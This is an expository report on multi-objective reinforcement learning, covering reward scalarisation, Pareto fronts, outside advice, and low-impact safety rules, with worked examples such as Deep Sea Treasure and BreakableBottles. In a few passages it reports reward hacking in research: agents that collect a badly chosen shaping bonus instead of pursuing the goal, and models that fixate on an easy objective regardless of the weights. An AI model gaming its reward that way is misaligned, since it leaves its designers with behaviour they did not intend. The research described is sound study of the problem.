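# Reinforcement learning with conflicting rewards and outside advice

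## Rewards with several components, and the forms advice takes

Reinforcement learning trains a computer program, the agent, by trial and error. The agent acts, receives a number called the reward, and changes its behaviour to collect more. Designers often want several things at once, and the rewards for them can conflict. *Thinking in Trade-Offs* (Röpke, 2026) uses the example of a traffic signal at a busy crossing. Switching the green light rapidly between the roads reduces drivers' delay but puts pedestrians at greater risk, while long pauses with every light on red make pedestrians safer but delay drivers. The two goals have to be balanced somehow, and people or programs outside the agent may be able to shift that balance with advice.

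If we ignore safety for now, the agent has a single reward. The *state* is what the agent observes before it decides, here the number of cars waiting on each road. The *actions* are the light settings. A *policy* is the rule that picks an action in each state, such as "give green to the longer queue". Each decision brings a reward of minus one per waiting car. The *return* is the sum of these rewards over time, with later rewards reduced by a *discount factor*. With a factor of 0.9, the next reward counts for 90% of its value, the one after that for 81%, and so on.

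Suppose ten cars are waiting on the north-south road and four on the east-west road. In Röpke's worked example, a green light empties its road, and one new car then arrives on each. Green for north-south leaves six cars at the next decision and three at every decision after that, provided the signal keeps serving the longer queue. The return is −14 − 0.9 × 6 − 0.81 × 30 = −43.7, where 30 is the discounted sum of three waiting cars at every decision from then on. Green for east-west leaves twelve cars at the next decision and three after that, for a return of −49.1, so serving the wrong road once lowers the return by 5.4. These two returns are *Q-values*. A Q-value is the return to expect from taking a given action in a given state and following a given policy from then on.

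An agent starts without these numbers and has to estimate them. Q-learning, a standard method, keeps a table with one entry per state and action, and after each step it corrects the entry it has just used:

Q(s, a) ← Q(s, a) + α [r + γ max Q(s′, a′) − Q(s, a)]

Here r is the reward, γ the discount factor, s′ the state that followed, and α a learning rate between 0 and 1. The bracketed term is the difference between the old estimate and a new one, which adds the reward just received to the discounted estimate of the best next action's value.

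This set-up is a Markov decision process, which consists of states, actions, transition probabilities, rewards, starting states and a discount factor. A *multi-objective* Markov decision process differs only in that its reward is a vector, with one number for each thing the designer cares about. For the signal, the vector might be (−delay, safety). Returns and Q-values then become vectors too.

Many engineers combine the reward components into one number at the outset. They guess at some penalties, train the agent, look at its behaviour and adjust the penalties until it seems acceptable. Hayes, Rădulescu and colleagues (2022), in *A practical guide to multi-objective reinforcement learning and planning*, call this a semi-blind process that leaves engineers guessing at other people's preferences. It also hides the reasons for a decision. In their example, a robot smashes a vase. With one combined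 reward, people can learn only that swerving would have lowered the value by 3.451. With separate components, they can see that swerving would have saved the vase but raised the chance of bumping into the dog by 0.5%, and they can argue about whether that was a good trade.

### Dominance, the Pareto front and scalarisation

Vectors are harder to rank than single numbers. For example, three policies for the signal can be compared on delay and safety, using figures from Röpke. Delay is in minutes per car, with a minus sign so that higher is better, and safety is on a scale from 0 to 10.

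| Policy | −Delay | Safety |
|---|---|---|
| A | −10 | 9 |
| B | −8 | 7 |
| C | −12 | 7 |

One policy *dominates* another if it does at least as well on every objective and better on at least one. B dominates C, since it is equally safe and four minutes faster. A also dominates C. Neither A nor B dominates the other, because A is safer and B is faster. The policies that no other policy dominates make up the *Pareto front*, which here consists of A and B. Nobody who wants both safety and speed should choose C, but the Pareto front doesn't determine whether to run A or B.

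*Scalarisation* picks one point by turning each vector into a single number. The simplest rule is a weighted sum. With a weight of 0.3 on delay and 0.7 on safety, A scores 3.3 and B scores 2.5, so the rule picks A. With the weights swapped, A scores −4.3 and B scores −3.5, so it picks B. Equal weights give a tie. Weighted sums are easy to compute and read, but on some fronts no set of weights can select certain points, which is one reason to use other rules.

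A weighted sum gives the same result whether the agent averages outcomes before or after scalarising them, but a nonlinear rule generally doesn't. Hayes and colleagues describe a commuter whose employer lets early days make up for late ones, so it makes sense to average the outcomes over many trips and then score the average. If the employer instead fines every late arrival, each trip needs to be scored before averaging.

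Not every preference fits this scheme. In *Optimising Utility Functions in Multi-Objective Markov Decision Processes*, Rodriguez-Soto (2026) gives the example of strict priority, where safety always comes first and delay only breaks ties, which no single-number score can represent in general. Rodriguez-Soto also notes that some scoring rules have no best policy, even in problems with finitely many states and actions.

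### What settles the trade-off

So far, the policy has depended only on the stated preference, meaning the weights someone assigns to the rewards. In practice, it also depends on the learning algorithm and may depend on an adviser. It helps to distinguish these influences because the behaviour alone does not show which of them produced it.

There is good evidence that algorithms can produce agents that don't follow the stated preference. In *Controllability in preference-conditioned multi-objective reinforcement learning*, de las Heras Molins, Yalcinkaya and colleagues (2026) trained agents that receive the weights as an input, so that one agent should be able to serve any preference. They ran each agent under 30 evenly spaced sets of weights and measured whether the return on an objective rose with its weight, using a rank correlation, which is 1 if the two always rise together and −1 if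 one always falls as the other rises. In Tetris the correlations ranged from 0.70 to 0.87, so the weights worked roughly as intended. In a battle-arena game the weight on towers had almost no effect (0.06). In Snake, more weight on the objective labelled "corpse" went with a lower return on it (−0.66).

The authors suspect that a flaw in the reward design caused that last result. Using weights that sum to one may also contribute, since raising one weight lowers the others, and an agent may need the behaviour that the other components reward. The figures come from the best of 30 training runs with one algorithm, so they show that the failure can happen but not how often. Perhaps more worrying, the usual scores did not reveal the failure. Hypervolume, a popular measure of how much of the space of outcomes an agent's results dominate, was 1.33 in the battle-arena game for an agent that never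 saw the weights and 0.37 for the one that did.

Researchers have reported similar results with language models. Many developers train them with group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), which compares several answers to the same prompt and reinforces the better ones. *MO-GRPO* (2025) proves that this comparison gives more influence to reward components with higher variance, regardless of how important the designer considers them. *GDPO* (2026) found that when one objective is much easier than the rest, the model often concentrates on it regardless of the weights. In *Multi-Reward Hacking* (2026), changing the weights affected when a secondary reward became dominant but not the end result.

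Weights can still be useful, but the same weight may affect behavior differently under a different algorithm. *Objective-Behavior Alignment* (2026) cites a related 2023 result by Booth and colleagues, who found that designers can overfit a reward function to one algorithm and its settings, and that the ranking of reward functions largely does not hold when those change.

### Where advice enters the learning loop

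In *Reinforcement learning with human advice*, Najar and Chetouani (2020) distinguish guidance, which concerns future actions, from feedback, which concerns past ones. They reserve the word "advice" for signals a teacher can give without performing the task. In this report, an adviser is any source other than the agent's own reward that influences its learning or choices, including a teacher who demonstrates the task.

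*A Conceptual Framework for Externally-influenced Agents* (Bignold, Cruz and colleagues, 2021) describes such arrangements in a common framework called assisted reinforcement learning. The framework has four parts: a source of information, an interpreter that translates the advice, an external model that stores it or passes it on, and the agent. The three links between them specify when the advice comes, what form it takes after translation, and how it modifies the agent.

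Bignold and colleagues give the example of Sophie's Kitchen, in which a simulated agent learns to bake a cake while a person watches and draws green or red bars on the screen. The interpreter converts each bar into a number, with the colour setting its sign and the length its size, and the agent adds this number to the reward from the kitchen. They class this as interactive assistance because the person can step in at any moment, whereas rules or bonuses fixed before training are planned assistance.

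An agent can take in advice when it updates the reward, during its internal processing, or when it selects an action. The traffic signal example shows how much the choice of stage matters. Suppose an adviser wants green for the east-west road in the state with ten and four cars, but the agent's own estimate favours north-south by 5.4.

An adviser can add extra reward at the reward update, which *Towards Interactive Reinforcement Learning with Intrinsic Feedback* (2021) writes as r′ = r + βh, where h is the adviser's feedback and β sets its strength. A bonus of 6 for the east-west light in this state raises that action's value from −49.1 to −43.1, just above the other action's −43.7. The agent now learns to serve the shorter queue and keeps doing so while the bonus continues. A well-chosen bonus can help a great deal. Bignold and colleagues describe an experiment by Randløv and Alstrøm in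 which an agent learning to ride a bicycle to a goal got there sooner with extra reward for heading the right way. If the bonus is badly chosen, the agent can collect it instead of pursuing the goal. The standard protection is potential-based shaping, which gives extra reward only for changes in a score attached to states.

An adviser can suggest an action at the action-selection step, and the agent takes it either always or with some probability. In a robot-football example, the advice was to move closer to the ball when far from it and to kick when near it. At the crossing, if an adviser insists on the east-west light, a Q-learning agent switches to it but still records what followed, and the entry stays at −49.1. When the adviser leaves, the signal goes back to north-south. This happens because the Q-learning update uses the *best* next action in the table, regardless of who chose the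 last one. SARSA, a closely related algorithm, uses the action the agent actually takes next, so an adviser's habits do affect the values of earlier states. Even with Q-learning, suggestions determine which states the agent visits, and therefore what it can learn.

Advice about action values can enter either when the agent chooses an action or during its internal processing. In action biasing, the agent chooses the action with the highest Q(s, a) + B × H(s, a), where H is the adviser's score for each action and B is the adviser's weight. *Learning Shaping Strategies in Human-in-the-loop Interactive Reinforcement Learning* (2018) gives this formula. The agent uses the sum only to choose and doesn't store it, so with B × H = 6, the signal serves east-west every time while the stored value remains −49.1. Alternatively, the adviser can add the 6 to the stored value during internal processing,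 but later learning gradually removes it. With a learning rate of 0.5 and accurate values elsewhere, one visit takes the entry from −43.1 to −46.1, and north-south is ahead again.

Token probabilities are the form of advice that matters for language models. A language model writes one token at a time, where a token is a word or piece of a word. The state is the text so far, the action is the next token, and the policy is the set of probabilities the model gives to all the tokens it could write. A teacher model can supply its own probabilities for the same position. Training then moves the learner's probabilities towards the teacher's, so the advice enters at the update and acts on the policy without going through a reward or Q-value. This advice is also much denser than the other kinds, because a teacher can supply probabilities for every token in an answer, whereas a reward for the finished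 answer is one number. It comes closest to what Bignold and colleagues call policy-shaping, which is advice that directly changes the agent's behaviour or choices.

### Several advisers at once

Bignold and colleagues see value in having more than one adviser because each may be expert in a different area of the problem. *Complex Model Transformations by Reinforcement Learning with Uncertain Human Guidance* (2025) accounts for this limited expertise by defining advice as values assigned only to the states an adviser can feasibly speak about. But advisers can contradict one another. Some are unreliable, perhaps only in certain states, and a few may be malicious. The agent can keep a separate model of each adviser, merge them all into one, or do both. To decide, it can combine the models, with or without weights, or follow the best one.

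Which of these is sensible depends on why the advisers disagree. Put one observer on each road at the crossing, both concerned with total delay and each able to see only one queue. Splitting Röpke's Q-values by road gives the figures they would report:

| Green light for | North-south queue | East-west queue | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| North-south | −23.26 | −20.44 | −43.70 |
| East-west | −31.84 | −17.26 | −49.10 |

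Each observer's figures favour that observer's own road, so a vote would end in a tie. Adding the figures favours the north-south light, since the east-west light would lose north-south traffic about 8.6 and gain east-west traffic only about 3.2. This resolves the disagreement because the observers know different parts of the same task. The sum works because both columns assume the same policy from the next step on. If each observer expected to control the lights afterwards, they would report different numbers. Weighting advisers by reliability also makes sense here, because there is a right answer.

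Suppose a bus company that wants short delays and a school that wants safe crossings replace the observers. Even if both know every fact about the junction, the bus company will choose policy B and the school will choose policy A. More accurate advice doesn't help, and past reliability is no guide to whose interest should count for more. Combining their advice means choosing weights for delay and safety, which is the scalarisation problem again.

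Bignold and colleagues discuss conflicts between sources briefly in their framework, citing Karlsson's warning that a single merged model may run into trouble when the sources are fundamentally incompatible. They also describe work by Tanwani and Billard, in which several experts demonstrate a task according to different strategies or preferences. The agent learns a set of policies, so it can satisfy any one of the experts or even follow strategies that none of them demonstrated. This avoids a bad compromise during training, but somebody still has to pick a policy from the set before the agent can act.

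## A submarine choosing between time and treasure: fixed weights

Weighted sums cannot reach every point on some Pareto fronts, and Deep Sea Treasure shows why with numbers small enough to check by hand. Peter Vamplew's research group designed this problem to test agents with several objectives. A submarine starts in the top left corner of a 10-by-11 grid and moves one cell at a time. Ten treasures lie on the sea floor, and the more valuable ones are farther away. The episode ends when the submarine reaches a treasure, or after 1,000 moves.

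Each move brings two rewards. The time reward is −1 on every move. The treasure reward is zero until the submarine reaches a treasure, when it equals the treasure's value. Without discounting, the outcome (−9, 16) means nine moves and a treasure worth 16. The Pareto front has ten points, one for the fastest route to each treasure, and runs from (−1, 1) to (−19, 124).

### Why only two treasures win

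If treasure has weight w and time has weight 1 − w, the nearest treasure scores w − (1 − w) = 2w − 1, and the farthest scores 124w − 19(1 − w) = 143w − 19. The two scores are equal when w = 18/141, or about 0.128. The farthest treasure scores higher than the nearest when w is above this value, and lower when w is below it. At w = 18/141, the ten outcomes score as follows.

| Moves | Treasure | Score at w ≈ 0.128 |
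|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | −0.74 |
| 3 | 2 | −2.36 |
| 5 | 3 | −3.98 |
| 7 | 5 | −5.47 |
| 8 | 8 | −5.96 |
| 9 | 16 | −5.81 |
| 13 | 24 | −8.28 |
| 14 | 50 | −5.83 |
| 17 | 74 | −5.38 |
| 19 | 124 | −0.74 |

The eight treasures in between also lose at every other weight. A treasure worth v that takes n moves to reach scores (v + n)w − n, which is a straight line in w. The farthest treasure has the steepest line, so its lead over those eight grows as w rises above 0.128, and the nearest has the flattest line, so its lead over them grows as w falls below 0.128.

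With these weights, extra moves are worthwhile only if they gain more than (1 − w)/w units of treasure each, on average. Going to the treasure worth 50 instead of the nearest one gains 49 units for 13 extra moves, or about 3.8 per move. Continuing from 50 to 124 gains another 74 units for five more moves, or 14.8 per move. So if it is worthwhile to go as far as 50, it is even more worthwhile to continue to 124.

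A graph with time on one axis and treasure on the other shows the same thing. The *convex hull* of the ten points is the shape inside a rubber band stretched around them. On the side with more treasure and less time, its edge runs straight from (−1, 1) to (−19, 124). At 14 moves, the edge is at a treasure value of about 90, but the submarine can get only 50 there. The other seven treasures between the ends also lie below the edge. Maximising a weighted sum is equivalent to moving a straight line, at an angle set by the weights, in from that side until it touches a point. The line can touch the ends of the edge but never the eight points below it.

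This makes weights a poor way to control the outcome. Raising w from 0.12 to 0.13 moves the submarine from a treasure of 1 to one of 124, and raising it further changes nothing. Hayes and colleagues give a more practical example, in which an engineer wants to double a power system's average output. Doubling the weight on output may not achieve this, because outcomes need not change in proportion to weights.

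One could object that the eight missing treasures are no loss. Suppose the submarine chooses at random before each trip, going to the farthest treasure with probability 4/9 and to the nearest otherwise. It then averages nine moves and 55.7 units of treasure, whereas the treasure nine moves away is worth only 16. Similar mixtures beat the other seven missing treasures. Röpke, Reymond and colleagues (2025) note in *Divide and Conquer* that the front is always convex if policies may be random.

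But no single trip takes nine moves. A crew with air for ten moves would suffocate on four trips out of nine. Röpke, Reymond and colleagues add that people often prefer deterministic policies for safety, accountability and interpretability, as with medical treatment protocols. So the objection holds only if the average over many trips matters and each trip doesn't have to be acceptable by itself.

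### The convex version

A second version of the problem, Convex Deep Sea Treasure, keeps the grid and the distances but changes the treasures' values. Most of the treasures between the nearest and the farthest are now worth much more, and each of the ten is the best choice for some range of weights.

| Moves | Treasure | Wins when w is between |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 0 and 0.057 |
| 3 | 34 | 0.057 and 0.077 |
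| 5 | 58 | 0.077 and 0.091 |
| 7 | 78 | 0.091 and 0.111 |
| 8 | 86 | 0.111 and 0.143 |
| 9 | 92 | 0.143 and 0.167 |
| 13 | 112 | 0.167 and 0.2 |
| 14 | 116 | 0.2 and 0.333 |
| 17 | 122 | 0.333 and 0.5 |
| 19 | 124 | 0.5 and 1 |

The switching points come from setting the scores of neighbouring treasures equal. For example, 2w − 1 = 37w − 3 gives w = 2/35, or 0.057. Each of the ten treasures has the highest score at some weight because each step outwards now gains less treasure per extra move than the one before. Going from 1 to 34 gains 16.5 units per extra move, the next step gains 12, then 10, and so on down to 1. A submarine can therefore reach a point where going further no longer raises its score.

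Even here, finding all ten treasures takes some care. The treasure worth 58 is the best choice over a range of weights only 0.014 wide, while the farthest treasure is the best choice for half of all possible weights. Someone who tried w = 0, 0.1, 0.2, ..., 1 would find at most six treasures.

### The experiment, and how to score it

Mannion, Devlin and colleagues (2017), in *Policy Invariance under Reward Transformations for Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning*, trained agents on both versions. They turned the two rewards into a weighted sum and used ordinary Q-learning. They tried 100 evenly spaced weights from 0 to 1 and repeated the whole experiment 30 times. Each agent began by moving at random and explored less as training went on. (They also ran agents with an adviser's bonus, which a later section covers.)

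In the original problem, the agents learned only two of the ten Pareto-optimal policies, the ones that go to the nearest and the farthest treasure. In the convex version they learned all ten. Since the grid, the distances and the learning algorithm were the same, the shape of the front explains the difference. A finer set of weights wouldn't have helped in the original problem. By the calculation above, 13 of the 100 weights favour the nearest treasure and the other 87 favour the farthest.

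Mannion and colleagues scored the results by *hypervolume*. With two objectives, this is the area of the region that the discovered outcomes dominate, relative to a reference point worse than all of them. Their reference point was 25 moves and no treasure. The farthest treasure takes six fewer moves than that and is worth 124, so it covers an area of 6 × 124 = 744. The nearest takes 24 fewer moves and is worth 1, but six of its 24 units of area overlap with the first rectangle, so it adds only 18. Together they cover 762, compared with 1,155 for the whole front. In the convex version, the agents achieved the maximum score of 2,166.

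Hypervolume depends heavily on the reference point. Moving it from 25 moves to 50 raises the score for the same two treasures from 66% of the maximum to 91% (3,862 out of 4,255). *Limitations of Scalarisation in MORL* (Shah and Jeewa, 2025) reports a similar result from repeating the original problem with 11 weights and a discount factor of 0.9. The weighted-sum agents again found only two treasures, yet scored 777.66 out of 801.84, or 97%. From that score alone, a reader would think the agents had found nearly all the treasures.

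*A Review of the Deep Sea Treasure Problem* (Cassimon, Eyckerman and colleagues, 2021) argues that the original problem is quite basic and not always representative of practical ones. Weighted sums do well on some other tasks. In Four-Room, where an agent collects three kinds of object, Shah and Jeewa got a hypervolume of 71 with weighted sums and 49 with a nonlinear rule, although 64 sets of weights produced no more than 14 distinct solutions. Weighted sums also remain common in new work, such as *Momba* (2026), which improves the neural networks used for these problems but considers only linear scalarisation. They are a reasonable choice when the front is convex, but designers usually don't know its shape in advance.

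### Units and scale

The effect of a weight also depends on the units of each reward. Suppose each move takes a minute and the weights are equal. If time is counted in minutes, the farthest treasure scores 52.5 and the nearest scores 0, so the submarine goes to the farthest. If time is counted in seconds, the farthest scores −508 and the nearest −29.5, so it goes to the nearest. The change of units moves the switching point from 0.128 to 0.898, even though nobody's preferences have changed. Li, Ju and Shroff (2024), in *How to Find the Exact Pareto Front for Multi-Objective MDPs?*, warn that a reward on a much larger scale can dominate the sum even when its weight is small.

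The usual remedy is to rescale each objective so that its worst value on the front becomes 0 and its best becomes 1. In the original problem, this puts the switching point at 0.5, whatever the units. Rescaling doesn't recover any of the missing treasures, because the front still has a dent. It also makes the meaning of the weights depend on which outcomes are available. Adding a treasure worth 1,240 would cut the rescaled value of every old treasure to about a tenth of what it was, so the same weights would express a different preference. *Foundation Pareto Flow Policy for Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning* (2026) uses a more local scale, taking the smallest and largest rewards from recorded runs with similar preferences.

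### Finding the whole front

Several methods avoid choosing weights in advance and try to recover the whole front. Pareto Q-learning, an older method, stores a set of reward vectors for each state and action and discards only the dominated ones. In Shah and Jeewa's experiment it found nine of the ten treasures. The tenth, worth 24 at 13 moves, was probably not a real miss, because discounting removes it from the front. With a discount factor of 0.9 it is worth 6.78, less than the 6.89 for the treasure of 16, which is also four moves closer. Pareto Q-learning needs a lot of memory, however, and Shah and Jeewa could not use it on Four-Room because there were too many states and actions.

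Röpke, Reymond and colleagues developed a method called Iterated Pareto Referent Optimisation (IPRO), which breaks the search into a series of ordinary single-objective problems. On the submarine's front it might go like this:

1. Optimise each objective alone. This gives (−1, 1) and (−19, 124).
2. Search for a policy that takes fewer than 19 moves and finds more than 1 unit of treasure. Suppose the search returns (−14, 50).
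3. Discard everything that (−14, 50) dominates, and rule out anything better than it on both objectives. What remains is a region with fewer than 14 moves and a region with more than 50 units of treasure.
4. Search for fewer than 19 moves and more than 50 units. This returns (−17, 74).
5. Search for fewer than 19 moves and more than 74 units. This finds nothing, so that region is closed.

The process continues until every region is closed or too small to matter. At each stage, IPRO limits how far any undiscovered point can be from the ones already found. If each search succeeds whenever a solution exists, IPRO converges to the full front. In practice the searches use neural networks, which can fail, so IPRO can go back and correct mistakes. The number of searches can grow exponentially with the number of objectives.

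Röpke, Reymond and colleagues tested IPRO on Deep Sea Treasure with three learning algorithms and five runs each. With two of the three, it recovered the complete front every time. Pareto Conditioned Networks, which train one network to aim for whatever return the user requests, also did so with less experience, but they lack IPRO's guarantee. Two methods based on linear weights left clear gaps in the front, as expected from its shape. On Minecart, a mining task designed to have a convex front, the same two methods came closer to the front than IPRO did.

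Other methods allow random policies. Li and colleagues prove that the front then lies on the surface of a flat-sided shape whose corners are deterministic policies, and that neighbouring corners almost always differ in the action taken in just one state. Their algorithm starts at one corner, tries every change to a single state's action, works out which flat faces belong to the front, and moves on to the next corners. It finds the exact front but needs to know all the transition probabilities and rewards. In the submarine problem, one change can turn the policy for the nearest treasure into the policy for the farthest, because the two need differ only in the first move, which is down for the nearest and right for the farthest.

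Kubo, Nakanishi and Ishii (2026), in *A Single Deep Preference-Conditioned Policy for Learning Pareto Coverage Sets*, train one network that takes the preference as an input. Because weighted sums tend to select only the corners of the front, even when it is convex, they use a nonlinear score. They prove that, in problems with finitely many states and actions, this score can reach every point on the front and a small change in preference changes the outcome only slightly. The proof doesn't cover neural networks, but their method had the best average hypervolume rank on eight test tasks, 1.75 against 4.25 for weighted sums. The method may still have difficulty with gaps in the front, since *GraphAllocBench* (2026) found that a score of the same type worked better than weighted sums on fronts with dents, but performed poorly when the front was also discontinuous.

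*SURF* (Jiang, Huang and Chen, 2026) keeps the weighted sum but changes which weights to try. The method solves the problem for a few weights, measures the distances between neighbouring outcomes, and picks new weights that should space the outcomes evenly. It was tested on a version of Deep Sea Treasure that penalises policies for straying from a reference policy, which makes the policies partly random and smooths the front. The largest gap between neighbouring outcomes was 17 times the smallest with evenly spaced weights, and 1.45 times with SURF. This addresses the crowding in the convex table above, where nine treasures share half of the weights. SURF can't recover the deterministic policies in the original problem's dent, because no weights lead to them.

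### What still has to be chosen

A complete front contains ten good policies for the submarine, and someone still has to choose one. In *Why Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning?*, Roijers, Whiteson and colleagues accept that a user's satisfaction with a policy is ultimately a single number, but they argue that designers often can't specify that number when training starts. Learning the front first lets designers postpone the choice until people can see the available policies.

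Hayes and colleagues think this also lets the right people choose, since engineers no longer have to guess at other people's preferences. The people responsible can compare actual outcomes and switch to another policy later if their priorities change. As an example of the benefit of looking at more options, Hayes and colleagues describe a controller that engineers had trained to engage a clutch quickly and smoothly using one combined reward. The results were acceptable, but a later study tried several scoring rules and found better policies.

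A submarine captain with air for 15 moves can choose the treasure worth 50 from the list, although no weighted sum would have selected it. If there is more air, the captain can see from the list that three more moves would bring another 24 units. Whether those moves are worthwhile depends on what else the crew could do with the time, which the reward vector doesn't include.

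## A robot that must not break bottles: thresholds and other nonlinear rules

Limits like the captain's air supply matter most when the second objective is safety. *Low-impact* agents are designed to do their task without disturbing their surroundings more than necessary. *Potential-based multiobjective reinforcement learning approaches to low-impact agents for AI safety* (Vamplew, Foale and colleagues, 2021) tested several rules for such agents on small problems, including one called BreakableBottles.

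A robot works in a corridor of five cells, with a supply of bottles at one end and a delivery point at the other. It can move left, move right or pick up a bottle, and it finishes once it has delivered two. It can carry both at once, but then it has a 10% chance of dropping one in each of the three cells between the ends. A dropped bottle breaks. (In a sister problem, UnbreakableBottles, the robot can pick it up again.)

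The task reward is −1 for every step and 25 for every bottle delivered. The safety reward is the change in a score for the state of the corridor, so the robot loses 1 when a bottle falls and regains it if it picks the bottle up. The researchers judge the robot by a third number that it never sees, which is the task reward minus 50 for every bottle left on the floor. This number represents what the designers care about but left out of the task reward. A public version, MO-Gymnasium's *Breakable-Bottles*, splits the reward into three components, with separate ones for time and deliveries.

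Suppose the robot is at the supply with one bottle in hand. Taking a second saves a trip but gives a 1 − 0.9³ = 27.1% chance of a breakage, after which fetching a replacement takes nine more steps.

| | Take a second bottle | Leave with one |
|---|---|---|
| Steps if nothing breaks | 5 | 13 |
| Average task return | 42.56 | 37 |
| Average safety return | −0.271 | 0 |
| Average hidden score | 29.01 | 37 |

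Hurrying gains 5.56 on the task reward and loses 8 on the hidden score. Whether the robot hurries depends on how it combines the first two numbers.

### One choice under several rules

With equal weights, the weighted sum is 42.29 for the second bottle and 37 for leaving with one, so the robot hurries.

*Thresholded lexicographic ordering* puts safety first, but only up to a threshold T. The robot compares actions by min(Q_safety, T) and uses Q_task only to break ties. With T = −0.1, taking the second bottle scores −0.271 and leaving with one scores −0.1, so the robot leaves with one. With T = −0.3, both actions meet the threshold, so the task reward breaks the tie and the robot takes the second bottle to save time. Unlike a weighted sum, a threshold can select points in a concave part of a Pareto front, such as the submarine's treasure worth 50.

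Smith, Klassert and Pihlakas (2021), in *Improving performance in multi-objective decision-making in Bottles environments with soft maximin approaches*, proposed smoother rules. A maximin rule looks only at the objective that is doing worst. Their soft versions give bad values extra influence without ignoring the rest. Each rule passes every Q-value through a curve f and adds the results. Their main proposal, the *split-function exp-log* rule, uses

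f(x) = ln(x + 1) for x > 0, and f(x) = 1 − e^(−x) otherwise.

Each additional unit of gain adds less to the score, while each additional unit of loss subtracts more. Taking a second bottle scores ln(43.56) + 1 − e^0.271 = 3.46, and leaving with one scores ln(38) = 3.64. The robot leaves with one because the logarithm shrinks the task advantage of a second bottle to 0.14, while the risk subtracts 0.31.

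| Rule | Second bottle | One bottle | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weighted sum | 42.29 | 37 | Second bottle |
| Split-function exp-log | 3.46 | 3.64 | One bottle |
| Exponential: 1 − e^(−x) | 0.69 | 1.00 | One bottle |
| Linear-exponential: 1 − e^(−x) + x | 42.98 | 38 | Second bottle |
| Squared error: x for the task, −x² for safety | 42.49 | 37 | Second bottle |

So a nonlinear rule isn't necessarily cautious. The squared-error rule is even less cautious here than the weighted sum, because squaring a number between 0 and 1 makes it smaller.

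### What happened when robots learned with these rules

Smith and colleagues trained agents for 5,000 episodes on four small problems and repeated each run 100 times. Besides the two bottle problems, they used Doors, where the quickest route leaves doors open behind the agent, and Sokoban, where the quickest route pushes a box irretrievably into a corner. After training, the best of the new rules and the threshold rule performed about equally well. The differences appeared during learning, which matters for a robot that has to learn among real bottles. These are average hidden scores over the training episodes:

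| Problem | Weighted sum | Weighted sum, safety × 100 | Split-function | Threshold |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BreakableBottles | 1.48 | 6.05 | 6.54 | 1.81 |
| UnbreakableBottles | 28.76 | 27.42 | 27.99 | 27.09 |
| Doors | −0.47 | 3.95 | 4.38 | 3.87 |
| Sokoban | −14.97 | 10.86 | −10.29 | 10.76 |

The split-function rule did best in BreakableBottles, and the squared-error rule (1.43) did no better than the weighted sum, as the worked choice would suggest. The threshold rule scored low for a different reason, since it ends up with a good policy. A robot that is still exploring often makes mistakes, so once it holds two bottles, every action that would finish the task may look too dangerous. It then avoids finishing until it explores less.

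Smith and colleagues also multiplied one reward at a time by 0.01, 0.1, 10 or 100. In BreakableBottles, changing the task reward hardly affected the split-function rule, which scored between 5.51 and 6.54. This is because multiplying two large returns by the same factor leaves the difference between their logarithms almost unchanged. The score was more sensitive to the safety reward. With that reward at a tenth of its usual size, the penalty for the 27.1% risk is only 0.03, less than the 0.14 gained by hurrying, and the score fell to 1.88. With it at 100 times its usual size, the penalty for the same risk is almost 600 billion, and the score fell to −3.49, presumably because even a tiny estimated risk outweighed any delivery.

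The column for the larger safety weight shows the plain weighted sum doing at least as well as the threshold rule in all four problems, which weakens the case for the nonlinear rules. The comparison slightly favors the weighted sum, because a weight of 10 still failed in Sokoban (−14.95) and nobody would have known in advance to use 100. But someone has to choose the right scale for the split-function rule too. It also needed a larger safety reward in Sokoban, where multiplying by 10 raised its score to 10.92.

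Two further experiments looked at why the split-function rule had worked. In one, Smith and colleagues rounded the Q-values before applying the curve, to imitate the abrupt step of a threshold. Rounding the safety Q-values to the nearest whole number cut the BreakableBottles score to 4.08, and rounding them to the nearest 100 cut it to 1.39. They take this as evidence that smoothness helps, but rounding also removes information, which weakens the evidence. For example, an expected loss of 0.27 bottles becomes zero.

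In the other experiment, they applied the curve to each reward as it arrived, and the advantage in BreakableBottles disappeared. The formula suggests this happened because the curve turns the task reward of −1 per step into −1.72, the same penalty it gives for a broken bottle. Hurrying saves 5.56 steps and breaks 0.27 bottles on average, so the benefit of saving steps now far outweighs the penalty for breaking bottles.

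Smith and colleagues give another argument for soft rules in an earlier workshop paper, *Soft maximin approaches to Multi-Objective Decision-making for encoding human intuitive values*. An agent with dozens of objectives will nearly always find that any action harms at least one of them, so a strict rule would usually favour doing nothing. They suggest the agent could ask a person for help when its nonlinear rule rejects the action a weighted sum would choose and the agent has no other workable plan.

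### Average damage or damage on each trip

As in the commuter example, the designer of a nonlinear rule u has to choose whether to apply it to the average return or to each episode's return before averaging. The first gives the *scalarised expected return*, u(E[Σ γᵗ rₜ]), and the second gives the *expected scalarised return*, E[u(Σ γᵗ rₜ)].

In the bottle example, the robot's choice depends on whether it applies u to the average returns or averages u over trips. Let u equal the task return, minus 100 if the safety return is below −0.3. Leaving with one bottle scores 37 by either method. Taking a second bottle gives an average safety return of −0.271, which is above the threshold, so u of the average returns is 42.56 and the robot takes the second bottle. On a single trip, though, the robot breaks either no bottles or one. It scores 45 on 72.9% of trips and 36 − 100 = −64 on the rest, so u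 averages 15.5 over trips and the robot leaves with one bottle.

### Remembering past rewards, and needing them after deployment

With a nonlinear rule, the best action can depend on rewards the agent has already received. *Multi-objective Reinforcement Learning With Augmented States Requires Rewards After Deployment* (Vamplew and Foale, 2026) gives a two-step example. In the first step, the agent receives a reward of (4, 0) or (0, 4) with equal probability. In the second, it chooses between the same two rewards. If u is the smaller of the two totals, the agent should choose the reward it didn't get before, which scores 4 every time. An agent that sees only its current state can't tell which reward that is, so it chooses wrongly half the time and averages 2.

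The standard solution is an *augmented state*, which adds the rewards received so far to what the agent observes. Vamplew and Foale point out, as earlier work had not, that an agent with an augmented state needs rewards for as long as it operates, even if its policy never changes again. An ordinary agent stops needing them once it has finished learning, because its policy depends only on the state.

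If a policy uses rewards as an input, the agent must keep measuring them after training. This is easy in a video game but harder on a robot, because researchers often measure a robot's rewards with motion-capture sensors, thermal cameras or accelerometers that exist only in the laboratory. If one of those sensors is missing or fails after deployment, the agent can't follow its policy, even if it can still observe its surroundings.

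Vamplew and Foale propose training a model to predict the rewards. This should be easier than learning a reward from human preferences, because the true rewards are available during training. But a model that predicts averages can mislead the agent. In their example, it would predict a reward of (2, 2) for the first step, which the agent never actually receives, and the agent would again average 2. If a different first action led to a guaranteed (3, 3), the agent should take that action instead. They therefore recommend using the predicted rewards during training as well, if the true rewards won't be available later.

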